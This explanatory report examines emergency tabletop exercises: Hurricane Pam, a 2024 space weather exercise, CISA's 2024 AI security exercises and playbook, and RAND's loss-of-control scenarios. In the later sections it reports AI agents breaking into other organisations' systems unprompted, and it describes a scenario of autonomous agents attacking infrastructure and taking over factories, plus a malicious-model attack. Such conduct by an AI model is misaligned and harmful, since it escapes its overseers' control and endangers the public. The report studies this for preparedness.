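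Planners normally write a plan, train people to use it and then test it in an exercise. Madhu Beriwal, the head of IEM, the firm that won the contract for Pam, estimated that this usually takes two and a half to four and a half years. Louisiana's planners thought they had about six weeks, so they reversed the order and designed an exercise in which the players would write the plan.

They also had to cut its scope. The state had proposed 14 subjects, ranging from evacuation to rebuilding, but FEMA considered this too expensive, so the state dropped six, including evacuation before the storm. FEMA staff later explained that other studies and plans already covered evacuation, and that the state thought it had it under control.

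### The storm and the people who planned for it

IEM held the first workshop 53 days after winning the contract. The weather and damage information came from the National Weather Service, the Army Corps of Engineers, the LSU Hurricane Center and other agencies, according to FEMA's *Hurricane Pam Exercise Concludes* (2004). One designer told the Sun Journal that the aim was a "worst-case but plausible storm".

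Pam had winds of 120 miles an hour and brought 20 inches of rain. It was more dangerous because it moved slowly. Beriwal (2006) told senators in *Preparing for a Catastrophe* that a slower hurricane builds up a higher storm surge, the mass of seawater that wind pushes ashore, and that about nine in ten storm deaths are from drowning. In the scenario, the surge flowed over the levees and left 10 to 20 feet of water in New Orleans. The scientist Ivor van Heerden also showed players a computer simulation in which such a storm passed west of the city and left more than 20 feet of standing water in some areas, according to PBS's *The Man Who Knew*.

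IEM estimated what the wind and water would do to 13 Louisiana parishes (counties) with 1.9 million residents and tourists. Its results included that the storm would destroy 233,986 buildings and cut off electricity to 786,359 people. A planner could use these figures to judge how much help to ask for, but they are more exact than any model of a hypothetical hurricane can justify.

More than 300 people from federal, state, parish and voluntary organisations worked on the scenario for eight days in Baton Rouge. They split into groups by subject, such as search and rescue, shelter, and medical care, and each group drafted its part of the response. This meant that people from different agencies who would have to work together in a flood settled the details with each other. Two weeks later, IEM compiled their notes into a 120-page draft.

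Wayne Fairley, who helped to run the project for FEMA, said in *Preparing for a Catastrophe* (2006) that the workshops produced a framework for developing a catastrophic plan rather than the plan itself.

### Pam's projections and Katrina

Beriwal gave senators a comparison of the scenario with the figures for Katrina available in January 2006, five months after the storm. These are the most important figures.

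| | Projected for Pam | Reported for Katrina |
|---|---|---|
| Flooding in New Orleans | 10–20 feet | Up to 20 feet in some areas |
| How the water got in | Over the levees | Through breaches in the levees |
| People who left before landfall | 36 per cent | 80–90 per cent |
| Deaths in Louisiana | 61,290 | About 1,100, with more than 3,000 people missing |
| People in public shelters before landfall | 55,000 | About 60,000 |

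Beriwal was assessing her own firm's work, and some of the paired figures in her full comparison measure different things. For example, she compared $40 billion of damage to buildings in Louisiana with $80 billion of losses from the whole hurricane. But she included the projections that were badly wrong as well as those that were close.

The largest error concerned deaths. The much higher rate of evacuation explains a good part of it, and a rough calculation shows how much. In Pam, 64 per cent of the 1.9 million people stayed, and about one in twenty of them died:

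61,290 ÷ (1,900,000 × 0.64) ≈ 0.05

If the evacuation rate in Katrina applied to the same population, between 190,000 and 380,000 people would have stayed. At Pam's death rate, about 10,000 to 19,000 of them would have died. The reported toll was far lower, and would have been only about 4,100 even if every missing person had died, so evacuation can't explain the whole difference. Katrina moved faster than Pam and passed about 15 miles east of the city, which may explain the rest. But IEM may also have assumed too high a death rate, and one hurricane isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

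FEMA's 2001 outline of the project had described a possible 5,000 deaths within the city, a twelfth of Pam's figure. The earlier figure covers a smaller area, but the size of the difference suggests how uncertain such estimates were.

Senator Joseph Lieberman nevertheless told the January hearing that a direct hit by Katrina would have killed 67,000 people, a figure the Senate chapter also gives for Pam. He was treating a scenario as a forecast, since the estimate assumed that most people would stay, and most had left by the time Katrina arrived.

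Beriwal thought Pam's projected death toll had helped persuade officials to get people out. She also credited accurate forecasts and heavy news coverage. If she was right about the officials, the exercise helped prevent some of the deaths it had projected. But the evidence for this is weak. The governor and the mayor had adequate warning 56 hours before landfall but didn't order everyone to leave New Orleans until 19 hours before it, according to the House Select Committee's *A Failure of Initiative*.

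The similarity between the projected and actual flood depths is weaker evidence for the modellers' method than it seems. They had calculated the effects of a slow storm whose surge went over the levees, but Katrina was a faster storm and the levees broke. Similar depths are less surprising in a city shaped like a basin, which can fill in more than one way.

The way the water entered mattered to the response, because water stops flowing over a levee when the surge falls but can keep pouring through a breach until the levels on both sides are equal or someone closes it. Senator Susan Collins, who chaired the inquiry, said in the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Preparing for a Catastrophe* (2006) that the state had left breaches out of the exercise when FEMA reduced the funding. The House Select Committee found that the lack of a system to warn of breaches helped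 delay repairs during Katrina. Players who had faced a breach in the exercise might have asked who would detect one and who had the materials to close it.

On the night before Hurricane Katrina made landfall, the Department of Homeland Security sent a report warning that a storm of Category 4 or above would probably cause severe flooding, levee breaches or both. It reached the White House Situation Room at 1:47 a.m. Yet three days later, President George W. Bush said he didn't think anyone had anticipated the levee breaches.

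The Pam scenario underestimated the effect on hospitals. IEM projected that 15 per cent of hospitals in the 13 parishes would be affected. Katrina affected every medical facility in New Orleans, and two weeks later only three of the 29 in Orleans and Jefferson parishes were fully working. These figures cover different areas, but a New Orleans hospital manager who planned around the 15 per cent figure would have expected far more neighbouring hospitals to be able to take patients than actually could.

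### The plans nobody finished

The first workshop left many subjects for later. FEMA had to postpone the next one, planned for September 2004, because it couldn't find $15,000 for participants' travel. That was about 1 per cent of the more than $1.5 million it had committed to the project by August 2005. The Senate chapter also criticises Louisiana for not paying the $15,000 itself.

Officials eventually held three more workshops, and the last ended five days before Katrina. A presentation to an emergency managers' forum (EIIP, 2005) called the plan at that point "version 1.0" and said Katrina required "version 10.0".

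Beriwal listed the subjects that the Pam workshops never reached, including security, command and control, communications, feeding people, and reuniting families. Several of these became major failures in Katrina. The House Select Committee found that severe damage to communications paralysed command, while the New Orleans police lost almost all effectiveness. Pam's organisers had recognised that these subjects needed work, so the gap came from unfinished work rather than a lack of imagination. Another workshop still might not have kept the police force working, because officers' own homes and families were in the flooded area and a written plan would have needed training and equipment behind it.

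Medical planners had done more, holding three sessions on temporary medical care, but they had not found a way to move patients out of hospitals and nursing homes surrounded by water, although that problem was predicted in the scenario.

### The buses

Transport is the clearest case of an unused scenario. In 2002, FEMA published a study showing that about 100,000 people in the New Orleans area had no transport of their own. The draft shelter plan from Pam assumed that school and city buses would evacuate them before a hurricane.

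In July 2005, a workshop in New Orleans looked at how to move people after the flood. The city's emergency director, Joseph Matthews, said that he had reserved buses but lacked qualified drivers, and that talks with other transport companies were incomplete. The participants' timetable called for 600 buses and 1,200 drivers to be in position 50 hours before landfall, but a FEMA transport supervisor at the workshop thought they would need 5,000 buses a day. The participants said they had finished less than a tenth of the planning for buses and passengers.

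A month later Katrina was approaching, and no level of government had arranged the buses. IEM hurried to finish a draft transport plan and delivered it to FEMA two days before landfall. Under the timetable, the buses and drivers should already have been in position. A more accurate flood model or a better estimate of deaths would have made no difference, because everyone in the room had accepted that tens of thousands of people would need transport.

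The missing buses also undermined one of the best ideas from the Pam exercise. Players had devised a "lily-pad" method of rescue, in which boats and helicopters take people to the nearest high ground and go back for more, while other crews move the survivors to a medical centre. Rescuers in Katrina had the boats and helicopters to use this method and saved thousands of people, but many were then stranded for days on dry ground without food or water because nobody had arranged vehicles to move them.

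Accounts vary widely on how much of the plan officials used. CBS News reported that it "was never put into effect". Beriwal relayed a federal official's guess that responders had used almost 75 per cent of it to some degree. The Senate chapter gives better evidence, because it traces individual ideas. Responders set up two of the three large medical centres that Pam's players had proposed. Louisiana's National Guard applied lessons from Pam about distributing food and water. FEMA placed IEM's staff in emergency centres to remind people what they had agreed. Early on 28 August, the day before landfall, the night manager of FEMA's national coordination centre reported that staff had gone through the Pam plan overnight and found federal tasks that nobody had yet dealt with.

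Under Pam's plan, federal agencies might also have to send help before anyone asked, which staff were still struggling to do in Cascadia Rising 11 years later. During Katrina, federal agencies took several days to move to this approach, according to the House Select Committee. The inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security noted widespread criticism of FEMA's response as slow and ineffective, in a passage quoted in beSpacific's *DHS OIG Issues Report Critical of FEMA's Katrina Response* (2006). On the exercise itself, the House committee found that officials had recognised the danger but had not fully implemented the lessons.

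### How a solar storm does damage

The second exercise dealt with space weather, the effects on Earth and in nearby space of eruptions on the Sun. An eruption can send out three things, which arrive at different times. A solar flare is a burst of X-rays and ultraviolet light, which travel at the speed of light, so it can disrupt radio as soon as observers see it. Fast particles can arrive tens of minutes to hours later and are a risk to astronauts, satellites and people in high-flying aircraft.

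The solar eruption most dangerous to power grids is a coronal mass ejection, a cloud of billions of tons of electrically charged gas that takes tens of hours or days to reach Earth. When the cloud hits Earth's magnetic field, it can cause a geomagnetic storm, in which the changing field drives electric currents through long power lines. These currents can damage transformers and black out whole regions. GPS and satellites can also fail. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the US weather agency, rates geomagnetic storms from G1 (minor) to G5 (extreme).

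Forecasters can see a cloud leave the Sun days before it reaches Earth, but they can't yet tell how much harm it will do. That depends heavily on the direction of the cloud's magnetic field, because a cloud transfers much more energy to Earth if its field points south. Spacecraft between the Sun and Earth can measure the direction only when the cloud passes them, about half an hour before it arrives.

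### An exercise with late forecasts

On 8 and 9 May 2024, officials from more than 35 departments and agencies took part in the first US space weather exercise to run from the solar eruption to recovery. Federal participants met at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) in Maryland, and state, local and tribal participants met at a FEMA office in Denver. Planning took about six months, according to Johns Hopkins APL's *Space Weather Tabletop Exercise After-Action Report* (2025).

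APL's space scientists led the work on the scenario. Forecasters from NOAA's Space Weather Prediction Center advised them, and a NASA office that studies space weather for Moon missions helped produce the data. Specialists in emergency management and critical infrastructure also contributed. The organisers deliberately left out private industry and other countries, which made a first exercise easier to run but excluded many of the people who would have to protect satellites and power lines.

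The scenario begins on 26 January 2028, with two American astronauts on the Moon and two more orbiting it. The Sun erupts twice, and forecasters misjudge the arrival of both eruptions. The times below are for the US east coast.

| Eruption | Forecast arrival | Arrival in the scenario | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 January, 3:08 p.m. | 27 January, 9:08 p.m. | 28 January, about 2:30 p.m. | 17.5 hours |
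| 28 January, 10:20 a.m. | 29 January, 8:25 a.m. | 29 January, about 9 p.m. | 12.5 hours |

The players therefore spent much of the scenario waiting for overdue clouds. They didn't learn that the second cloud's field was very strong and pointed south until the cloud passed the spacecraft, which left them about 30 minutes. Both clouds arrived late, so the exercise didn't test what officials would do if one came before they had finished preparing.

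Other injects tested whether the players could tell what was happening. During the first radio failures, one agency suggested a cyberattack might be the cause, while NOAA and the Air Force attributed them to the Sun. Later, grid operators sent electricity from the Denver region to the Pacific Northwest. The second cloud then caused a G5 storm and blacked out Denver, and players learned that a large transformer serving its airport was damaged. They had to reconsider whether the region could spare the power it was sending.

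APL shows a simulated map of the electric fields behind the blackout, but its account of the scenario doesn't explain how those fields made the transformer fail, which a sceptical engineer would want to know. The players concluded that there was too little research on what such storms do to critical infrastructure, so the scenario's writers may have had little to draw on.

### What the players found

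The first problem was that NOAA's notices gave physical measurements, and players without a scientific background couldn't work out what these meant for a city, so APL had to supply plainer summaries with each inject. FEMA's staff wanted to know where the power might fail and whether radios and GPS would work, but the forecasters replied that they were uncertain. The staff overwhelmingly preferred more information, even if less certain, to a few reliable facts.

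When the second cloud hit, evaluators saw the amount of information begin to overwhelm participants, who kept turning to the scientists in the room for explanations. In an actual storm, many emergency centres would have no scientist to ask.

The planning gaps were more serious. The players found that the country had no detailed interagency plan naming who would make the final decision on how to share scarce resources. In 2019, the federal government had told its departments to assess how space weather could affect their operations, but very few had done so, and several players said they didn't know how. FEMA's Denver staff expected headquarters to supply prepared messages for the public, but nobody had written any.

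APL also recommended better forecasting, more satellites, public education and a classified exercise. The classified exercise would cover national security, because the effects of a solar storm can resemble a cyberattack and commercial satellite companies have no legal duty to report failures. APL also found that such exercises are an effective way to prepare for complex threats, but its evidence for this is weaker because it comes mainly from the players' own ratings. On average, about 43 people completed the feedback forms. All agreed that the exercise had produced important dialogue, and 93 per cent agreed that it had improved coordination.

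### The real storm

On the second day of the exercise, NOAA's forecasters issued their first severe geomagnetic storm watch in almost two decades. Some key participants had to divide their time between the simulated storm and the real one, now known as the Gannon Storm. The timing was a coincidence, but the people who would have to cooperate were already together and had just discovered what was wrong with their warnings.

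During and just after the exercise, NOAA and FEMA rewrote the daily briefing from FEMA's national watch centre so that it described likely effects instead of solar physics. They also set up calls in which space weather specialists gave updates as the storm developed, and the State Department passed NOAA's information to more than 260 embassies and consulates. The change to the briefing is unusually good evidence that an exercise affected a response, because the same people identified the problem and fixed it within days. It also required no purchases or extra staff.

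The storm also supported the finding on forecasts. NOAA's centre judged that advance warning and good communication had limited many of the effects, but said it still lacked the science and equipment to predict accurately when a storm would arrive and how strong it would be. The delays invented for the exercise therefore reflected a real weakness, though one storm is not enough to establish whether errors of 12 to 17 hours are typical.

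The severity of the two storms is harder to compare. APL's findings describe no real counterpart to the scenario's Denver blackout, so the reported consequences were milder, but the storm itself may not have been physically weaker. Operators may have prevented damage by acting on the warnings, or the power grid may be tougher than it was in the scenario. APL mentions that forecasters face a related difficulty, because people tend to think nothing happened when a warning works.

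APL published its report ten months after the Gannon Storm and notes that the storm reinforced many of the exercise's findings. Readers can't always tell which evidence came from the players' discussion and which from the storm. Both point to the same conclusions about coordination and forecasting. The storm provided much less evidence on the exercise's hardest questions, such as who would decide which region gets scarce electricity, or how Denver would cope with a long blackout. Officials who managed the Gannon Storm well could still find in a worse one that nobody has the authority to decide which region gets power.

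## The US cybersecurity agency's AI incident exercises of 2024

On 13 June 2024, five weeks after officials worked through the fictional solar storm, the US government held its first tabletop exercise with private companies on an AI security incident. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend the country's computer networks and critical infrastructure, ran it at a Microsoft office in Reston, Virginia. CISA held a second exercise later that year and used both to write a playbook, which it published in January 2025.

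The organisers of the solar storm exercise had left out private industry. CISA needed companies to take part in its exercises because they build and run most of the AI systems that an attacker might target, and because the government may learn of a breach only if a company reports it.

### The first exercise

The Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), the part of CISA that plans with industry, led the exercise. CISA announced the next day that it had lasted four hours and brought together more than 50 AI specialists. The companies included Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Palantir and several firms that sell security products for AI systems. The FBI, the National Security Agency and the defence and justice departments also took part. CyberScoop's *CISA leads first tabletop exercise for AI cybersecurity* reported that 15 companies participated and that the cybersecurity agencies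 of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK observed. Lisa Einstein, who facilitated the discussion, became CISA's first chief AI officer that summer, according to Axios' *CISA names first-ever chief AI officer* (2024).

CISA's list of participants doesn't include FEMA or any electricity company, hospital or water utility. The players knew a great deal about AI and computer security, but the people who would have to cope with a failed service were mostly absent.

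CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* gives four objectives for the exercises:

- Explore what information organisations could share after a cyber incident involving an AI-enabled system.
- Examine how companies would respond to an AI incident with several stages.
- Identify weaknesses in the response plans of companies and government.
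- Assess what agencies, companies and foreign partners can do, and what they need, when they share information and work together.

An evaluator could not time or count any of these. Players can meet or miss FEMA's sample objective, a public alert within 15 minutes, but they can "explore" information sharing without finding out whether a warning would reach other companies that night or the following week. The vagueness is understandable in a first exercise, because there was no agreed plan to test. As with Hurricane Pam, the organisers wanted the discussion to help write a plan.

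### What the players had to decide

CISA gave reporters few details at first, but by 18 June it had published the scenario document. WaterISAC's *AI Preparedness/Resilience* (2024) describes it as three modules with injects, discussion questions and the outcomes the organisers wanted. Four hours allows at most 80 minutes for each module, and less after the opening and closing speeches.

The law firm Alston & Bird listed some of the main events in the scenario. An attacker uses AI in a phishing campaign, sending messages that trick employees into giving the attacker access. The attacker also tricks an employee into downloading a malicious generative AI model onto the company's systems. The attack grows serious enough that companies and the government have to share information about it.

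Responders first have to decide whether they are dealing with an AI incident. Clayton Romans, JCDC's associate director, told CyberScoop that an incident could threaten an AI system or another system that an AI had created. A security team that has seen only a few odd messages may not know which of these it faces, or whether AI is involved.

They then have to decide whom to tell. The possible contacts at the exercise included CISA, the FBI, the National Security Agency, model developers and security firms, and a company might have reasons to tell one and not another.

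Last, they decide what they may share. Other companies could use a detailed warning to check their own systems. But Alston & Bird points out that the details could reveal which company was attacked, how it uses AI, or that someone has found a new kind of attack. Competitors might also receive the warning. The firm suggests that companies will share more if CISA keeps their identities confidential and limits who sees what.

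Because CISA published the document, organisations that weren't invited can hold the same discussion. WaterISAC, which passes security information between water utilities, encouraged its members to do so. They would still have to work out for themselves what such a breach would mean for their pumps and treatment plants.

### The evidence behind the scenario

Romans said the scenario explored "threats we are seeing now", according to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024). Kyle Wilhoit, a threat researcher at the security company Palo Alto Networks who took part, said the players also speculated about how attackers might use AI in future. The discussion therefore mixed current threats with informed guesses, and CISA's public summaries don't separate the two.

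The phishing campaign has good support in hindsight. In *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reports that AI makes it possible to produce high-quality phishing messages. But the report came out more than two years after the exercise, so it cannot show what evidence the scenario's writers had.

The scenario's malicious model needs separate evidence. GAO's summary describes two real attacks from 2026. In one, an attacker used AI agents to test malicious software against security products. In the other, an attacker with little skill used commercial AI services to exploit stolen passwords. Both attackers used AI as a tool, but neither case involved a company that had installed a corrupted model, the part of the scenario most specific to AI.

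The exercises provide the least evidence about how people would behave. Players can say they would recognise the attack, call CISA early and persuade their lawyers to release the details, but a tabletop exercise doesn't test whether they would. The companies taking part had also chosen to work with the government, so they were probably more willing to share information than most.

CISA's announcements don't name the people who wrote the scenario or any specialists who checked it, whereas the ShakeOut report named the members of its expert panels. A sceptical security engineer who reads the announcements therefore has to take the scenario largely on JCDC's authority.

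### The second exercise and the playbook

Scale AI, a company that supplies training data for AI models, hosted the second exercise. CISA used it to test a draft of the playbook with AI companies and with infrastructure operators that were adopting AI. This filled part of the gap left by the first exercise. CISA says about 150 specialists took part in the two exercises, so the second probably had around 100. CISA's announcement doesn't name the infrastructure operators, so outsiders can't tell whether they ran power grids, hospitals or something else. CISA's page on the series includes the first exercise's scenario but not the second's.

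The network equipment company Cisco took part in both exercises. Cisco writes in *Advancing AI Security and Contributing to CISA's JCDC AI Efforts* that testing the draft made the playbook practical. CISA also credits the exercises with refining the text, but its announcement doesn't identify any changes. In the case of the Gannon Storm, by contrast, the organisers could point to a specific briefing that NOAA and FEMA had rewritten.

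CISA published the *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* on 14 January 2025, two weeks after its original deadline and six days before President Joe Biden left office. It is for organisations that develop, provide or use AI. CISA's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook Fact Sheet* (2025) describes it as guidance on voluntarily sharing AI-related security information with CISA and other partners through JCDC. The playbook also sets out categories of information that would be useful to infrastructure operators outside JCDC.

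CISA explains what it "may" do with the information it receives. The word "may" leaves the decision to CISA, so a company that reports a breach is not guaranteed any particular kind of help.

A playbook usually sets out who does what in a given kind of crisis. This one is narrower, because all the purposes CISA lists for it concern sharing information, working together and raising awareness. None covers keeping a hospital or waterworks running after staff have shut down a compromised AI system.

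There is a reasonable case for keeping reporting voluntary, since a company may report sooner and in more detail if it doesn't fear a penalty for doing so. But the companies with the most embarrassing breaches have the strongest reasons to stay silent, which is why California and New York have made some reporting compulsory. In CyberScoop's *CISA's AI cybersecurity playbook calls for greater collaboration*, a former official of the Department of Homeland Security and US Cyber Command argued that trust would be key to making voluntary reporting work.

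Companies that share such information rely partly on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which shields them from some of the legal risks. Federal News Network's *CISA at a crossroads amid workforce cuts, paused partnerships* (2025) noted that the act was due to expire on 30 September 2025. That was less than nine months after the playbook came out, so a company's lawyers couldn't assume that the protection would last.

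### What CISA published about the gaps

CISA does not appear to have published a full after-action report on either exercise. It wanted to find weaknesses in companies' and agencies' response plans, but on its public pages it doesn't say which weaknesses the players found, who was supposed to fix them, or whether anyone has. Some secrecy is normal, since a list of unprotected systems would help attackers. FEMA faced a similar problem after Cascadia Rising. It left out the names of local governments but still described how staff had waited for requests that never came. CISA could have published findings at that level of detail without exposing a particular company.

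Most of what is public about the exercises comes from interviews. Romans told Axios that the first exercise helped CISA work out whom to contact at companies when an AI incident happens, and helped companies work out whom to contact in government. He also told CyberScoop that one aim was to agree on a vocabulary with companies new to this kind of work. These results are modest but believable for a four-hour meeting. The most successful parts of Cascadia Rising also depended on people who had already met.

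Lucas, a participant who supports the project, gives the most detailed criticism in *Thoughts*. He praised how CISA ran the exercise and wanted more of them, but thought "information sharing" was too broad a problem to solve. He argued that organisers should first ask what each organisation lacks and what would make it worthwhile for others to supply it. He suspected companies already have ways to share information but hold back because the risks outweigh the benefits. If he is right, a new reporting channel will achieve little unless CISA also reduces those risks.

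Lucas also noted how different the participants were. A cloud provider, an AI developer and a security firm hold different data and may be each other's customers, suppliers or competitors. Even government agencies sometimes struggle to share information with one another. He could imagine working with any of the organisations in the room, but found it hard to define one set of rules for sending information to all of them. He thought CISA might need more specific rules about who receives which information and which details to remove first.

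Lucas and other participants disagreed about whether AI incidents need their own plans. Participants told Axios that an attack on an AI-enabled system would require a different playbook from an ordinary hack. Lucas's first impression was that hospitals, banks and others will adopt AI as a technique, and that their existing procedures can adapt, even if events move faster. Several of the companies at the exercise sell protection for AI systems and so have a commercial interest in the view that such attacks are special, though the view may still be right.

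If Lucas is right, CISA could add AI events to the exercises that hospitals and banks already hold. But those exercises would miss something if the other participants are right, and organisations would need separate plans and different specialists. A published account of where ordinary procedures failed during the 2024 exercises would have been good evidence of who is right.

### Why the exercises covered only security breaches

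Both exercises were about cybersecurity incidents involving AI-enabled systems. CISA wanted players to look "beyond conventional cybersecurity incidents", but the events began with an attacker. The exercises left out accidents, loss of control, and AI agents that break into other organisations' computers without anyone telling them to, as happened during several companies' tests in 2026. When an agent does this, the developer, which would normally report an attack, may be responsible for it.

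CISA attributes the exercise's scope to its role as national coordinator for the security of critical infrastructure. It presented the exercise as part of its AI roadmap and of JCDC's priorities for 2024, which were to build incident response capacity and reduce AI-related threats to infrastructure. This division of labour is sensible if another agency prepares for the other kinds of AI incident, but CISA didn't name such an agency in its announcements.

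The choice also affected who was invited. A security breach calls for investigators, model developers and intelligence agencies, and they were well represented. An exercise on a failed service would have needed the operators who restore it and the emergency managers who look after the public in the meantime.

### The playbook and its sponsors since 2025

Jen Easterly, then CISA's director, promised the agency would update the playbook regularly. No revised edition appears to have come out by early December 2026, and there is no public account of responders using it in a real incident. Some may have used it privately, since companies often keep breaches confidential.

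In July 2025, the Department of Homeland Security failed to renew a contract in time, and the contractor's staff at JCDC fell from more than 100 to 10, according to people who spoke anonymously to Cybersecurity Dive. JCDC has few federal employees and relied on contractors to write memos, arrange meetings and maintain relations with more than 100 agencies. CISA said it was taking steps to avoid any effect on its work but declined to describe them.

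Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) reported in May that CISA as a whole had lost about a third of its workforce since the start of 2025. By then its acting director was telling staff that the agency planned to hire more than 300 people, although the president's budget proposed cutting as many as 766 more jobs. Michael Daniel, head of the Cyber Threat Alliance, an industry group, told Cybersecurity Dive that cuts to staff, travel and joint forums were making it hard for CISA's employees to meet companies at all. The main reported benefit of the first exercise was knowing whom to call, and such contacts are lost when people leave.

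The government has also given similar work to newer bodies. CISA helped plan a centre where AI companies would share information about threats, but the plan was still a draft memo circulating among agencies when Cybersecurity Dive reported on it. In July 2026 the White House announced a group of AI developers and providers of essential services to share information about security weaknesses, according to Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026).

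On 4 October President Donald Trump announced another body, the "Super Intelligence Force". Geller (2026), in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*, reported that it is to coordinate the government's dealings with infrastructure operators, AI firms and civil society groups. CISA had no visible part in it and was still missing from public discussion of the task force a month later, though it may be contributing out of public view. Experts told Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, that the new body could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without the agency. A company that discovers a compromised AI system now has more federal bodies to choose from than the players did in 2024, and the playbook predates the newest of them.

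CISA is still active on the subject. An executive order gave it new AI tasks in 2026, though a specialist quoted in IANS's *CISA Moving Quickly to Implement New AI Executive Order* (2026) doubted that it had enough experienced staff left to carry them out well. In its strategic plan, CISA promises deeper partnerships (Geller, *CISA promises proactive defense in new strategic plan*, 2026), which are also a priority in an internal memo from November (Geller, *CISA sets operational priorities for partnerships, risk assessments and systemic action*, 2026). In early December, it issued guidance on containing intrusions by AI agents more quickly (Eddy, *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions*, 2026).

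There is no public sign of a third exercise in the JCDC series. In July 2026, members of the House of Representatives considered how to respond to simulated Chinese cyberattacks on American infrastructure in a tabletop exercise about a crisis over Taiwan. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game*, reports that the attackers used AI. The exercise gave legislators practice with the political choices in such a crisis, but it did not test whether a company with a compromised AI system could still reach the right person at CISA.

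## RAND's exercises for American officials: uncontrolled AI agents and an AI-assisted pandemic

CISA's exercises started with a human attacker and left out AI systems that act on their own. RAND, an American non-profit research organisation, took up that subject in spring 2025. Its after-action report *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise in which uncontrolled AI agents attack machines and infrastructure around the world. A second after-action report, *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026), describes ten runs of an exercise about a pandemic that begins with an AI-generated virus.

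Both belong to a series on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which has several competing definitions, including an AI that can do every intellectual task at least as well as a person. Smith and colleagues argue that AGI's effects could be so large, and are so hard to foresee, that the US government probably can't rely mainly on policy made in advance. They expect policy to develop through crises that force officials to respond. Officials can still prepare for those crises, and RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* recommends that the government plan for contingencies that include loss of control.

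### How a Day After exercise runs

RAND calls the format "Day After". The name comes from a 1983 television film about the aftermath of a nuclear war, according to *The Day After 2* (Lawson, 2026), a critical history of such exercises. RAND adopted the name in the early 1990s and used it for a series of games about cyberattacks.

In the AI version, 10 to 16 people meet for two hours and need no preparation. For Robot Insurgency, they play the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level officials who advise the president in a crisis. Each player represents the interests of an assigned post but doesn't have to imitate anyone who has held it. A facilitator plays the National Security Advisor and chairs the meeting.

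The exercise has two turns. In the first, an expert briefs the players on intelligence reports and public news about the crisis and takes questions. The players discuss what the events mean for national security, consider courses of action that their imaginary staffs have prepared, and recommend one to the president. The second turn opens with another briefing, and the crisis has usually worsened. At the end, the facilitator asks the players to reconsider their earlier decisions. In some runs they also "backcast", working backwards from the crisis to identify actions that could have prevented it or limited the harm.

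RAND normally sets its scenarios 12 to 18 months in the future and tells players to assume that politics, technology and known weaknesses are otherwise much as they are today. Players then don't have to learn about an invented world, but the scenarios date quickly. Robot Insurgency is set in late 2025 or early 2026, which has already passed.

A note-taker records the discussion, and RAND analysts who watched the exercise then search the notes for the issues on which the players' decisions depended, the capabilities the players wished they had, and the playbooks they wanted someone to have written. Unresolved issues are candidates for research or intelligence gathering, while missing capabilities and playbooks are candidates to build or write now. The players had no existing plan to follow, and RAND did not grade them.

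Because each session is short, RAND can hold many. By October 2025 it had completed 52 runs of nine scenarios, with more than 1,400 hours of play in total, as Rich Girven reported in the newsletter of the RAND centre responsible for them. That works out at about 13 players per run:

1,400 player hours ÷ (52 runs × 2 hours) ≈ 13

RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* page now puts the number of simulations in the hundreds.

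*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes another scenario, in which China starts a $200 billion programme to build AGI within a year and an American company then claims to have built it. Girven also said that RAND would publish a report on a scenario called Cyber Surprise. Other organisations have held similar exercises. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes a crisis simulation in Washington on 8 April 2025 about a possible loss of control at an AI company. Afterwards, one player said there was "no plan, no manual" for any of it.

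### The attack in Robot Insurgency

As the first turn begins, a large cyberattack has killed 26 people in Los Angeles and disrupted services across the United States. It has affected driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and the computers that control water and power systems. Intelligence agencies report similar attacks in other countries but can't say who is responsible. The players have to decide how to respond and how to prevent another attack.

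The second turn takes place a week later. Investigators have confirmed that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and started to take over factories. Nobody knows the agents' goals, and they don't communicate with the government. The players must decide which of their earlier recommendations still make sense and what else to do.

Smith and colleagues wanted the scenario to be useful for both a very large cyberattack by a state using AI and a loss of control over an AI. They treat these dangers as related because an uncontrolled AI would have to act through computer networks, at least at first. Officials might therefore see the same early signs in both cases.

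### Who the players were

RAND invited current and former officials, its own analysts, and researchers from universities and think tanks. The makeup of the four groups differed a great deal.

| Players | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former government principals | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Current or former government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 10 |
| Senior analysts | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 18 |
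| Junior analysts | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 | 15 |
| **Total** | **14** | **13** | **12** | **11** | **50** |

Only 17 of the 50 players had worked in government at these levels, and 11 of those 17 were in the fourth run. In the third run, nine of the 12 players were junior analysts. Smith and colleagues usually report how many groups raised a point but not which groups, so a reader can't tell whether former deputy secretaries and junior analysts wanted the same things. That would be useful to know before using the findings to predict how a real committee would behave.

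Smith and colleagues wanted this mixture because they thought people with different experience would notice different problems, which matters when nobody knows what form a crisis will take. But some relevant experience seems to have been missing. They list the departments of defence, state, the Treasury and commerce, and the intelligence agencies, as sources of government players. They don't mention the Department of Homeland Security, which includes FEMA and CISA, and their table has no category for people from AI companies or utilities.

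### Whom to blame

In all four runs, the players first had to work out who had attacked. Their preferred response depended on the answer, and the responses to different attackers conflicted.

| Suspected attacker | Response the players favoured | Relations with China |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and act first to stop Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait | Confrontation |
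| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Cooperation desirable |
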